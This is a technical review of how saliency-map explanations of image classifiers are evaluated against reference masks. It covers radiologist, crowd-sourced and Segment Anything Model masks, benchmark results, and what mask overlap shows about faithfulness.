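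Dadras and colleagues counted the actions that the software recorded for each expert composition mask. Each mask started from candidate regions that a segmentation model had proposed, and the median was eight actions per mask.

Costs are harder to find for medical masks. For *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024), three breast radiologists, each with at least five years of specialised experience, drew boxes around cancers on mammograms. There were 1,496 patients with cancer and two views of each breast, so the job required roughly 3,000 boxes or more. The paper describes the radiologists, their software and their monitor, but does not report their hours or fees.

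The radiologists in that study had the pathology reports, so their boxes show where the confirmed cancer was, which may differ from what they would have marked from the image alone. On the test images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM saliency map fell in or near the box for 41% of cancers. Two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, scored 30% and 35%. Counting only the cancers that the network detected raised these figures by at most one percentage point, so its missed cancers don't explain the low scores.

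It is hard to judge how bad 41% is without knowing what another radiologist would have scored. The three radiologists drew their boxes by consensus, and Cerekci and colleagues chose not to measure how well they would have agreed working separately.

### Radiologists as a benchmark

CheXlocalize, a chest X-ray benchmark that a group at Stanford University published in 2022, includes a human score. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience created the reference masks by outlining ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists, with 9 to 18 years of experience, outlined the same findings and separately marked the single most representative point of each. The human score comes from comparing these outlines and points with the reference masks.

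All five radiologists knew which findings were present and had instructions on what to outline. For "support devices", they had to outline pacemakers, catheters and tubes but ignore heart-monitor wires and stickers. A network could well use those wires to predict that a patient has a support device. If it did, a faithful map would lose points because of the annotation rules. The Stanford group describes such masks as slow and expensive to obtain, but it gives no hours or prices either.

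The group tested seven saliency methods. It ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4), and Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion only on DenseNet121. The networks were trained only on image labels. To compute IoU, the group used Otsu's method to convert each map into a region. Using thresholds tuned on masks instead did not significantly change the comparison with the radiologists. The main scores included only findings that the classifier had detected, so that its misses wouldn't lower the maps' scores.

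Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best. Across the ten findings, its mean IoU was 24.0% worse than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%) and its hit rate was 29.4% worse (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative differences, so an IoU of 0.38 against a human score of 0.50 would be 24% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% on IoU and 65.9% on hit rate.

The classifier detected support devices well, with an AUROC (the AUC computed over X-rays instead of pixels) of 0.969, but its maps located them poorly, with a mean IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. The coarseness of the maps may explain the low IoU, even if the network relied entirely on the devices. Tubes and catheters are long and thin, while each of the Grad-CAM map's 14 by 14 cells covered a square roughly 140 pixels wide in an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so the highlighted area would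 extend far beyond a catheter's outline. Across all findings, IoU was higher for large ones and lower for elongated or irregular ones, which fits this explanation. Coarseness explains the low hit rate less well, although a map's peak needs to be only slightly off to miss a thin tube.

Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). For consolidation, its IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists'. Since IoU can't exceed 1, the radiologists' score for consolidation must have been below 0.44.

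The human benchmark measures agreement between two groups of radiologists, which can be low when a finding has no sharp edge. Grad-CAM's higher score on consolidation therefore doesn't mean that it was better than radiologists at finding it. Suppose the reference mask covers 100 pixels of a hazy area, and another radiologist outlines 40 pixels, half of them inside the mask. Their IoU is 20/120, or about 0.17. A blurry heatmap that covers the entire mask plus 100 pixels around it scores 100/200, or 0.50. The heatmap scores higher because it is large, even though it doesn't show where the finding ends.

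The hit rates support this reading, because Grad-CAM didn't significantly beat the radiologists on any finding by that measure. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) lists human hit rates that range from 1.00 for pneumothorax (air around the lung) to 0.51 for consolidation. For consolidation, the point that a radiologist considered most representative lay outside the reference mask about half the time, so radiologists disagreed about more than its edges.

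The highest human IoU was only 0.72, for an enlarged heart. An IoU of 0.5 could therefore be well below the human level for one finding and above it for another, and an average over ten findings would not show this. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in training. The three benchmark radiologists were certified in Vietnam, and the Stanford group notes that countries and institutions teach radiologists to recognise findings differently.

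The group also found that IoU rose with the classifier's confidence (rank correlation 0.285 over all findings) and suggested that the maps might be safer to use when confidence is high. Part of that correlation probably comes from the scoring. For this analysis, the group blanked every map whose predicted probability fell below a cutoff, so any real finding below the cutoff got an IoU of 0. When the group used hit rates on detected findings instead, confidence correlated positively with the score for only four of the ten findings.

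The first public release was a development set of 234 X-rays with 643 masks. The test images are now public too, and Wienholt and colleagues used them to evaluate a network designed to be easier to explain. It cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. It classified the ten findings about as well as a standard network of the same type, with an average AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908. Its maps had an average hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the standard network and 0.814 for the radiologists. For support devices the hit rate was 0.668, against 0.272 for Grad-CAM. This shows that a map can hit thin devices, though the two maps explain different networks.

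The IoU results depended on which cases were included. On detected findings alone, Grad-CAM++ had the highest mean IoU, 0.238, and the better of the two patch-based maps had 0.168. When false alarms and missed findings were also included, the patch-based map had the higher mean, 0.069 to 0.054. Wienholt and colleagues consider the broader score more relevant to clinical use. But a false alarm gets an IoU of 0 whatever the map highlights, so this score also depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

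They also warn against treating the gap between maps and radiologists as a failure of explanation. For an enlarged heart, a radiologist outlines or points to the whole heart, but a network may need only the heart's edges, which show how wide it is. The radiologists' hit rate for this finding was 0.97, while the best map's was 0.46. Some of that gap may arise because the map highlights the evidence that the heart is too large rather than the whole heart.

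### Asking people to mark the evidence

To get closer to the evidence, Mohseni and colleagues asked ten crowd workers per image to draw around the areas that "explain" the target object. They used 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Pooling the ten drawings gives each pixel a value that depends on how many people selected it, whereas an ordinary object mask counts every pixel of the object equally.

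The researchers then removed everything outside the object's exact outline to correct for imprecise drawing. This also removed any background that people had marked on purpose, so the masks can't show that a leash, for example, helped someone recognise a dog.

To compare the two kinds of mask, they generated Grad-CAM maps for 100 images of cats and dogs and scored each map by its mean absolute error:

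$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i - r_i|$$

Here $r_i$ is the reference value at pixel $i$, and both $s_i$ and $r_i$ run from 0 to 1. The score is 1 − MAE, which needs no threshold.

The choice of mask can reverse a ranking of saliency maps. For example, a dog covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image. All ten annotators select the 5 pixels of its face, and two of them also select the 15 pixels of its body, so the pooled values are 1 for the face and 0.2 for the body. One saliency map highlights only the face and another only the body.

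| Map | Score against object mask | Score against pooled mask |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Body only | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Mohseni and colleagues report that annotators tended to select facial features in pictures of living things. An object mask is a coarse substitute for these annotations because it gives a paw or a patch of fur as much weight as the face. The body therefore counts for more overall because it is bigger.

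The two masks gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.896. The researchers also asked 200 other crowd workers to rate from 1 to 10 how well each heatmap explained the object. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores against the pooled masks and 0.268 with scores against the object masks. Scores against the pooled masks were closer to people's opinions, but they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in ratings, compared with 7% for the object masks. The paper's significance levels are puzzling because it reports stronger significance for the weaker correlation, though both should be based on the same images.

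The ratings are an imperfect standard. Raters were more critical of maps that missed part of the object than of maps that highlighted background, and none rated any map below 3. The pooled mask's better correlation with ratings makes it a better test of plausibility, but Mohseni and colleagues say their masks don't measure faithfulness.

Pooling can also hide disagreement. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone found a region somewhat relevant, or that half the annotators considered it essential and the rest ignored it. The composition masks of Dadras and colleagues include an extreme case. To explain the label "horizontal", one expert might mark the sky and another the ground below the same horizon. The average of those two masks is 0.5 everywhere, so it gives no information about location, even though the experts agree about the horizon.

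Three experts marked each of the 1,327 test cases in that dataset, so their disagreement can be measured. The Dice coefficient between two experts averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.95 for "rule of thirds", where the subject stands off-centre, to 0.53 for "pattern". Dadras and colleagues handled the sky-and-ground problem by swapping the marked and unmarked areas of a mask when that improved its agreement with the first expert's. They swapped at least one mask in 51% of the "horizontal" cases. They publish results with and without the swaps, which is wise because swapping can only make the experts appear to agree more.

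Blurring the regions that the experts marked lowered a classifier's raw score for the label by 1.02 on average, against 0.16 for random regions of the same size. The classifier had been trained on the same labels. Blurring the regions that a segmentation network predicted lowered the score by 1.16, even though those regions matched the experts' masks only moderately. The regions people mark as evidence clearly overlap with those the classifier uses, but the regions that best match people's masks aren't necessarily the ones that affect the classifier most.

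### The eight datasets of Saliency-Bench

Few evaluators collect new evidence masks on this scale. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight datasets with what they call ground-truth explanations, and many of the masks came from datasets that others had made for other purposes.

| Dataset | Images | Source of the masks | What the masks record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | 5,000 photographs, 3,454 with masks | Five annotators, with reviews by others | Regions people considered relevant to "man" or "woman" |
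| Environment-XAI | 5,000 photographs, 3,052 with masks | Five annotators, with reviews by others | Regions people considered relevant to "natural" or "urban" |
| Disease-XAI | 5,250 CT slices, half with nodules | Up to four radiologists per scan | Lung nodules on which at least half of them agreed |
| Cancer-XAI | 361 CT slices, 281 with tumours | A medical student, with corrections by a radiologist | Pancreatic tumours |
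| Security-XAI | 17,654 security X-rays, half with prohibited items | An existing dataset | Boxes around the items |
| Pet-XAI | 7,390 photographs | An existing dataset | The whole cat or dog |
| Action-XAI | 11,511 photographs | An existing dataset of explanations | Regions that justify an action label |
| Object-XAI | 4,318 photographs | PASCAL VOC 2012 | The whole object |

Zhang and colleagues describe the human effort behind such annotations as prohibitive but don't say how much time or money it takes. For the gender and environment datasets, they asked people to mark the evidence for a label. The action masks may also record evidence, although they class them as extracted foreground, along with the pet and object outlines. They present those outlines as proxies for human explanations. That description is generous for the pets, which belong to 37 breeds, because the mask covers the whole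 animal when the ears or the coat may be what distinguishes two breeds.

The medical masks come from specialists, though the paper is slightly inconsistent about who drew the pancreas masks. They are credited to a student and a radiologist in the main text and to four radiologists in the appendix. The scans with and without tumours came from different sources, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. The COVID-19 classifiers of DeGrave and colleagues picked up laterality markers from data with the same weakness.

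Scores from different datasets in the collection are not comparable. With ResNet-18, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 0.496 on Object-XAI and 0.130 on Gender-XAI. Part of this gap may come from differences in what the annotators were asked to mark, because a coarse map usually overlaps better with a whole object than with the smaller area someone might mark as evidence.

The Object-XAI results also need checking before anyone uses them to rank methods. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.216. If the Object-XAI masks are about as large as those in the PASCAL images that Stalder and colleagues tested, chance alone would give a hit rate of about a third. A rate well below that is hard to square with a mean IoU of almost 0.5, and may indicate a mistake in the masks or the scoring code.

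## Masks produced by a segmentation model

An evaluator who can't pay people to draw outlines can use a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to an object. Its output is called a machine mask. Older segmentation models recognised only a fixed list of objects and needed many human masks of each one for training, so they are of little use to an evaluator who has no human masks. With a promptable model, the user indicates an object in a new image and the model outlines it, even if its training images contained nothing of that kind.

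The best known of these is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. One part of the network turns the picture into a grid of features, and another encodes the prompt, usually a point or a box. A decoder combines the two and predicts which pixels belong to the indicated object. A point can also be negative, marking an area to leave out of the mask.

The evaluator prompts the model for one or more candidate masks, selects one, checks it against the image and uses it as the reference region for scoring the saliency map, as if a person had drawn it. Selection matters because prompts are ambiguous. A click on an infected blood cell could refer to the parasite, the cell or the clump of cells around it. SAM can also run without a prompt and outline everything it can separate, but then someone has to pick out the relevant masks.

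The prompt shouldn't come from the saliency map under evaluation. If the evaluator clicks on the map's brightest pixel, the model will outline whatever lies there. The map will then score a hit nearly every time, even if the model has outlined a patch of background.

### The malaria study

In *Utilizing Segment Anything Model for Assessing Localization of GRAD-CAM in Medical Imaging*, Kellener, Ngo and colleagues (2023) tried to replace human annotation with SAM masks. They used 1,364 microscope images of blood smears, in which people had drawn boxes around roughly 80,000 cells and labelled each cell by type. They fine-tuned MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, to detect whether a smear contained any malaria-infected cells, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly.

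They then made Grad-CAM maps for all 886 images with infected cells, some of which the network must have trained on. They scored each map twice, once against the human-drawn boxes around the infected cells and once against SAM masks of those cells.

| Score | SAM masks | Human boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve, mean | 0.2212 | 0.2982 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, median | 0.1752 | 0.2642 |
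| AUC-Judd, mean | 0.7846 | 0.7832 |
| AUC-Judd, median | 0.9206 | 0.9164 |

Kellener and colleagues prompted SAM with the human boxes, so the two references were not independent. They did this only after their attempts without boxes had failed. Without a prompt, SAM outlined brain tumours only partly or missed them, and it had similar trouble with pneumonia and malaria images. Text prompts such as "malaria" and "cell" did not significantly improve the results. They also let SAM generate masks freely and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to filter out the irrelevant ones, but CLIP's classifications were inconsistent and inaccurate. A search for malaria images using a medical version of CLIP returned pictures unrelated to blood cells. Raising the contrast helped SAM isolate the infected part of one simple cell image, but not of a more complex one.

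So a person still had to find every infected cell. SAM saved only the work of turning a box into an outline, which takes about 72 seconds for an everyday object, going by the annotation times in the previous section. That saving is useful, but Kellener and colleagues present the method as going beyond the need for human annotation, and they didn't demonstrate this.

Kellener and colleagues interpret the lower precision-recall area as a sign that SAM masks are a stricter reference, since a box also counts saliency in its empty corners as correct. This is true, but a smaller region also has a lower chance level, which they give as the region's share of the image. They don't report mask areas, so readers can't calculate the chance levels from the paper, but they can make a rough estimate. Blood cells are roughly round, and a circle fills π/4, or about 79%, of the tightest square around it.

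Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so they may not distinguish a cell from the corners of its box. In that case, at every threshold, a map highlights the same share of the cell as of the box. Replacing the box with the mask then leaves recall unchanged and lowers precision to 79% of its previous value. The mean area would therefore fall from 0.298 to about 0.234. The reported value is 0.221, so the smaller region could account for about five-sixths of the drop. If the boxes were slightly loose and the cells filled only 74% of them, the smaller region would account for the whole drop. This is only an estimate, because the cells aren't perfect circles and an average over 886 images needn't behave like a single image. Still, most of the difference may come from the size of the region rather than from how strict the reference is.

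Kellener and colleagues also infer from the nearly equal AUC-Judd scores that the SAM masks lay inside the boxes and weren't faulty, but the scores don't establish this. If a map barely varies across a cell, a mask covering half the cell gets about the same AUC as one covering all of it.

The gap between the mean and the median AUC seems more informative than the gap between the references. With SAM masks, the median was 0.92 and the mean was 0.78. The better half of the images therefore averaged at least 0.92, which means the worse half averaged at most 0.65, when chance is 0.5. So Grad-CAM located the infected cells poorly on a large share of the images, whichever reference is used.

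### Prompting with words and examples

Text prompts have improved a lot since 2023. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that accepts a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", an example, or both. An example is a box around one object, labelled to include or exclude objects like it. The model returns a mask for every matching object in the image, whereas each point or box prompt in earlier versions produced a mask of one object. An evaluator with a thousand photographs of dogs could type "dog" instead of drawing a thousand boxes.

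SAM 3 predicts whether something is in the image separately from where it is. It computes one presence score for the whole image and a matching score for each candidate object, then multiplies each matching score by the presence score. If the presence score is 0.2 and the best candidate scores 0.9, the result is 0.18, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the model would return no masks. This helps prevent masks of things that aren't there. It may also be why an unfamiliar medical term sometimes produces no mask.

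Words can also be ambiguous. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and it isn't obvious whether a "mirror" includes its frame. Carion and colleagues had three experts annotate their test images and allowed for more than one valid interpretation. Someone who scores saliency maps against a single mask has chosen one interpretation, perhaps without noticing.

Text prompts alone mostly fail on medical images. In *MedSAM3*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) prompted SAM 3 with phrases of up to three words, such as "breast tumor" and "polyp", and compared the resulting masks with existing human-made ones. They also fine-tuned the model on medical images and named the result MedSAM-3. The table gives the Dice coefficients for four of their datasets.

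| Target | SAM 3, text | SAM 3, text and box | MedSAM-3, text | MedSAM-3, text and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour in ultrasound | 0 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Optic cup in retinal images | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Skin lesion | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Polyp in endoscopy | 0 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The boxes came from the human masks, so they were tighter than most boxes a person would draw. The fine-tuning also needed human masks, and even then text alone reached at most 0.57.

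The wording of the prompt had a large effect on SAM 3's results. On one set of tissue images in which the targets were cell nuclei, it scored 0 with the prompt "nuclei" and 0.68 with "cell". When Liu and colleagues prompted it with "liver", it often outlined the lungs, and with "lesion", it often selected the surrounding skin. They could see that "cell" worked better because they had masks to compare the results with. An evaluator without masks would have to judge each prompt's results by eye, which is easy for liver and lungs but much harder for a faint tumour.

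Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images*, compared more kinds of prompt. They used the word "lesion" for every dataset, and their example was a tight box around one randomly chosen lesion in the scan. In a separate test they gave the model a tight box for every lesion. These are the Dice coefficients for seven public datasets, with no fine-tuning:

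| Target | Text | Example | Text and example | Box for every lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain metastasis | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Stroke lesion | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Lung tumour | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Liver tumour | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Pancreatic tumour | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Colon tumour | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kidney tumour | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

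The text-only result for kidney tumours is 0.09 in the paper's table and 0.02 in its prose, but both values are very low.

The results with examples are less useful to evaluators without masks than they look, because each example was a box around a real lesion in the same slice. If the slice contains only one lesion, the example already marks the lesion the model is supposed to find. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding an example in every slice may be impractical in a clinic, and they suggest reusing a small library of examples for all images. That would save much more work, but they haven't tested it.

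The two studies also got different results when they gave SAM 3 boxes, with polyp scores of 0.77 in one and 0.95 in the other. Liu and colleagues gave it one box, around the largest connected part of the target, as an example to accompany the text prompt. Xu and colleagues gave it a box for every lesion to show directly what to outline. The studies also used different selections of test images. The term "box-prompted" therefore does not fully describe how a mask was made.

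Non-medical words can also fail as prompts. In *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model*, Niehorster and Nyström (2026) got no masks from SAM 3 when they prompted it with "iris" or "sclera". The prompt "pupil" worked, with an average IoU between 0.76 and 0.79 on four collections with 14 million eye images in total. In a single image, an IoU of 0.78 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of about 0.88. The previous version, SAM 2, did better with point prompts, at 0.85 to 0.91, so the newest model isn't always the best choice. SAM 3 also returned a mask for "pupil" in 24% to 30% of frames where no pupil was visible, and the same kind of error could produce a lesion mask on a healthy X-ray.

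In these results, the masks depend mostly on a box drawn by someone who can recognise the lesion. Almost anyone could draw a box around a common object in a photograph, but an expert still has to mark tumours, though with boxes instead of outlines.

### Masks at the wrong scale

A segmentation model can accurately outline the wrong object. When Kellener and colleagues ran SAM on images of single infected cells, it tended to outline the whole cell instead of the parasite inside it. Such a mask looks good at a glance because its edge follows a real boundary in the image.

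Here too, the choice of mask can reverse a ranking. For example, one saliency map of an infected cell, map A, might have 60% of its saliency on the parasite and 20% on the rest of the cell, while map B has 10% on the parasite and 80% on the rest of the cell. Map A has the higher relevance mass accuracy if the mask covers only the parasite (60% versus 10%), but map B has the higher accuracy if the mask covers the whole cell (90% versus 80%).

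| Reference region | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Whole cell | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Map A scores much higher than map B against the parasite mask, but map B scores higher against the cell mask. Correcting for chance doesn't resolve this disagreement, because both maps have the same chance level for a given mask.

A segmentation model may also return the parasite in some images and the whole cell in others. If the share of images with a cell mask is $p$ and every image resembles this one, the average scores are

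$$\text{A} = 0.6 + 0.2p \qquad\qquad \text{B} = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

Map B's method scores higher than map A's when $p$ exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Below that point, the ranking is right for someone who wanted parasite masks, but the gap is too small. With cell masks in half the images, the averages are 0.7 and 0.5, a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Errors at the edge of a mask usually do less harm, provided they are small and don't favour one kind of map. If a 20-pixel mask includes 2 wrong pixels and misses 2 right ones, its Dice coefficient is 36/40, or 0.90. Mass accuracy can then change by at most the share of the saliency in those four pixels, and the pointing game result changes only if the map's peak is on one of them.

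Mask errors matter more for small targets. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side, its Dice coefficient is 0.98 for a target of 100 by 100 pixels but 0.82 for one of 10 by 10. Consistent errors are also worse than random ones. If a segmentation model always leaves out the blurred edge of a tumour, every method that highlights the edge will lose points, and averaging over more images won't correct this.

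### Keeping only the images with clean masks

Discarding images with bad masks may leave a set that differs from the discarded images in ways that affect the scores. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, used SAM masks, which they call ground truth explanations. They started with about 400 ImageNet photographs, after leaving out 39 classes because they found the pictures of snakes and lizards unpleasant to work with. They then checked the photographs by hand and discarded greyscale images, images with more than one instance of the object and images for which SAM had failed to produce a clear and accurate mask. This left 189 photographs.

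The classifier correctly classified 89.94% of these images, compared with 78.7% of the full ImageNet validation set. Some of that gap may come from the choice of classes, but a single object with a clear outline is probably also easier to classify, and easier to locate with a saliency map, than a partly hidden one in a crowded scene.

Discarding the difficult images can also change which method scores higher. Suppose 60 of 100 images are clear and 40 are cluttered. One method hits the object in 80% of the clear images and 40% of the cluttered ones, while another hits it in 75% and 60%. The second method leads by 69% to 64% over all the images, but discarding the cluttered ones puts the first ahead by 80% to 75%.

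Selection may also have affected Nur and Sadat's main finding. To fool the classifier, they altered the images in ways too small for people to notice. Its accuracy fell to 58.73% with one kind of attack and 45.50% with another, but the average IoU of the Grad-CAM maps barely changed, from 34.66% to 33.67% and 32.75%. They suggest that IoU may not be sensitive enough to detect an attack. But the maps may have stayed on the object because there was little else in the picture to highlight. Nur and Sadat had discarded many cluttered photographs, in which an attack might have shifted the map to something else.

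Text prompts can cause the same problem even when no one chooses images by hand. If the model returns no mask for faint or unusual lesions and the evaluator skips those images, mostly easy images remain. Evaluators should report how many images they dropped and why. If the images have labels, they can also compare the classifier's accuracy on the kept and dropped images without further annotation. A large gap suggests that the scores may not apply to the full set.

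### Estimating mask quality without a reference

An evaluator with thousands of machine masks will want a way to find the bad ones. In *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images*, Senbi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a network, EvanySeg, to estimate a mask's Dice coefficient from the image and the mask alone. They overlaid each mask on its image, cropped the result to the prompt box, and trained the network on 619,044 of these crops with known Dice coefficients.

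The hardest test used tissue images and masks from a segmentation model that was outside the SAM family and not used in training. The main version's estimates correlated with the real values at 0.51 overall, 0.56 for large objects and 0.41 for small ones. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. That may be enough to decide which masks a person should look at first, but not to declare a particular mask correct. Senbi and colleagues also warn that the estimates can noticeably misorder masks of similar quality.

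When EvanySeg's estimates were used to choose the best of three masks for each image, the choice was right about 90% of the time on one dataset and 77% on another. The benefit was small because one model was usually the best. Always using SAM's mask gave average Dice scores of 84.6% and 89.2% on the two datasets, and choosing with EvanySeg raised these to 85.2% and 90.6%.

This kind of estimate can't reliably show that a mask is at the wrong scale. If the box surrounds an infected cell, an accurate outline of the cell is a good mask for that box, even if the evaluator needed a mask of the parasite inside the cell.

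Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Mask Fidelity*, compare two masks with the help of a model that matches images with text. For each mask they make two versions of the image. One keeps the masked region and blurs everything else, and the other blurs the masked region and keeps everything else. The mask's score is

$$F(M) = P(c \mid \text{keep}) - P(c \mid \text{erase})$$

where $P(c \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the image-text model gives to class $c$ for that version of the image. Suppose a mask covers a whole building. The model might give "building" a probability of 0.9 when it receives only the masked region and 0.2 when it receives only the rest, for a score of 0.7. If a second mask covers half the building, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.2.

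Cao and colleagues applied this to 10,731 pairs of human and machine masks for aerial and satellite images. The machine mask scored higher in 62% to 85% of pairs for man-made classes such as buildings, roads and cars, while the human mask more often scored higher for ambiguous types of land cover. Three annotators judged a sample of disagreements without knowing where the masks came from, and the score matched the majority judgment 81% of the time. A machine mask can therefore be better than a human one, at least where human annotators tend to simplify outlines or miss thin structures.

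The method depends on a second model that recognises the class. Cao and colleagues used one made for aerial images, but Kellener and colleagues' experience with CLIP suggests it would be risky to assume the same success with blood cells. The wording also matters, because "infected cell" should favour a mask of the whole cell and "parasite" a smaller one, so an evaluator can't use the score to decide which of the two to ask for.

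People can do this checking too, and it is quicker than drawing masks. In the project that produced SAM 3's training data, annotators accepted or rejected each proposed mask and then checked whether the masks covered every instance of the phrase. The second check matters for saliency maps because, if a smear has two infected cells and the reference region includes only one, saliency on the other cell counts as an error. Carion and colleagues later trained language models to make both checks, which roughly doubled the speed of annotation. They report near-human accuracy on the images and phrases in their own project, so an evaluator with a new medical task would still want an expert to check a small sample.

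### Agreement among models as a reference

Saliency maps can also supply the reference region, without object masks. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations*, Li and colleagues (2021) make a saliency map of the same image for each classifier in a committee and combine the maps into a consensus. They score each classifier by how similar its map is to the consensus. They report that the consensus tends to line up with segmentation masks, and that more accurate classifiers tend to score higher.

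Averaging the saliency maps of several classifiers doesn't require anyone to draw or prompt anything, and it partly cancels out random noise in the individual maps. But classifiers that learned from the same data are likely to share its shortcuts, and averaging doesn't remove an error that they all make. The COVID-19 classifiers described earlier relied partly on laterality markers. Suppose that nine out of ten such networks have 70% of their saliency on the marker and 30% on the lungs, while the tenth has all of its saliency on the lungs. The average map then has 63% on the marker and 37% on the lungs. If each map is scored by the share of saliency it has in common with the average, the nine networks with the shortcut each score 0.93, and the one without it scores 0.37.

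In this example, all ten maps could be perfectly faithful. The low score shows that the tenth network differs from the others, but it is not evidence of a fault in the network or its map. The saliency method can also produce false agreement. If Grad-CAM gives every network a broad blob near the centre of the image, the consensus will be nearly the same as the centred blob used as a baseline.

A committee is more informative if its members learned from different data, for example from hospitals that use different markers. Even then, the disagreements may be the most useful result, because they show which images and networks to inspect. Similarly, if the segmentation models SAM 2 and SAM 3 both outline the whole cell, their agreement is weak evidence that the cell is the right region, because they come from the same family and may make the same mistakes.

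## What agreement with a mask shows about the model and the saliency method

Good overlap with a mask does not by itself show that a saliency map is faithful, though papers often treat it as if it does. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU, alongside deletion and insertion, as measures of fidelity, another word for faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Compact IoU, call overlap with a mask "locality faithfulness". Elisha and colleagues are more careful and list localization scores separately from faithfulness scores.

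### The premise behind the inference

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a faithful explanation as one that identifies all and only the image regions that substantially influence the output. A mask can represent those regions only if the model relies on all of the masked region and nothing else. A network may instead recognise a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove, a dog by its face alone, or a train by the train and the tracks together.

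Stalder and colleagues state that their comparison assumes an ideal map would cover the whole object, and they concede that this is wrong when a classifier needs only the face. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) object to such assumptions, arguing that a rigorous study shouldn't take it for granted that networks reason as people do.

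A mask that only roughly matches the model's evidence could still be useful, and it is possible to work out how rough it can be. Let $B$ be the region the map highlights, $M$ the mask and $U$ the region the model used, treating "used" as a yes-or-no property of each pixel. One minus IoU behaves like a distance, so going from $B$ to $U$ directly can't be longer than going through $M$. It follows that

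$$\text{IoU}(B,U) \ge \text{IoU}(B,M) + \text{IoU}(M,U) - 1$$

If the map and the mask have an IoU of 0.8, and the mask and the model's evidence have an IoU of 0.9, the map and the evidence must have an IoU of at least 0.7 (0.8 + 0.9 − 1). But real maps rarely score that well. The highest mean IoU that Wienholt and colleagues found on detected chest X-ray findings was about 0.24. At that level, the formula guarantees that the map overlaps the evidence only if the mask and the evidence have an IoU above about 0.76.

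The same reasoning gives an upper limit:

$$\text{IoU}(B,U) \le 1 - |\text{IoU}(B,M) - \text{IoU}(M,U)|$$

Suppose a network uses only a dog's face, which fills a quarter of the dog's mask, so the face and the mask have an IoU of 0.25. A saliency map with an IoU of 0.9 against the mask can have an IoU of at most 0.35 against the face. In this case, a very high score against the mask means that the map wrongly marks much of the dog that the network did not use.

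### Four cases

A network can use the object or a shortcut, and its saliency map can be faithful or not. Hospital markings on X-rays illustrate all four combinations. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the images from these two sites, so the shortcut was easy for a network to learn.

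Enlarged hearts were almost as unevenly distributed, at 2.5% and 33.7%. Those counts imply that sorting by hospital alone would detect them with an AUC of about 0.82. Suppose a network learns to detect enlarged hearts from such data, and each hospital prints its own marker in the corner of the image. This is a simplification, since Zech and colleagues found that many parts of the image helped identify the hospital. The evaluator has a mask of the heart that covers 20% of the image, so the chance level is 0.20. The scores below are invented.

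| What the network uses | Is the map faithful? | What the map highlights | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Yes | Heart | 0.90 |
| Heart | No | Edges of ribs and shoulders | 0.10 |
| Marker | Yes | Marker | 0.01 |
| Marker | No | A blob in the centre | 0.70 |

If the network uses the marker, the faithful map scores near zero and the centred blob scores well. From the scores alone, an evaluator can tell which maps highlight the heart, but not which are faithful.

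A high score can still be evidence that a map is faithful. Let $p$ be the probability that the network uses the object, and $h$ the probability that an unfaithful map lands on the object. If a map's faithfulness doesn't depend on what the network uses, a faithful map scores high with probability $p$ and an unfaithful one with probability $h$. A high score therefore multiplies the odds that the map is faithful by $p/h$, which raises them only if $p > h$.

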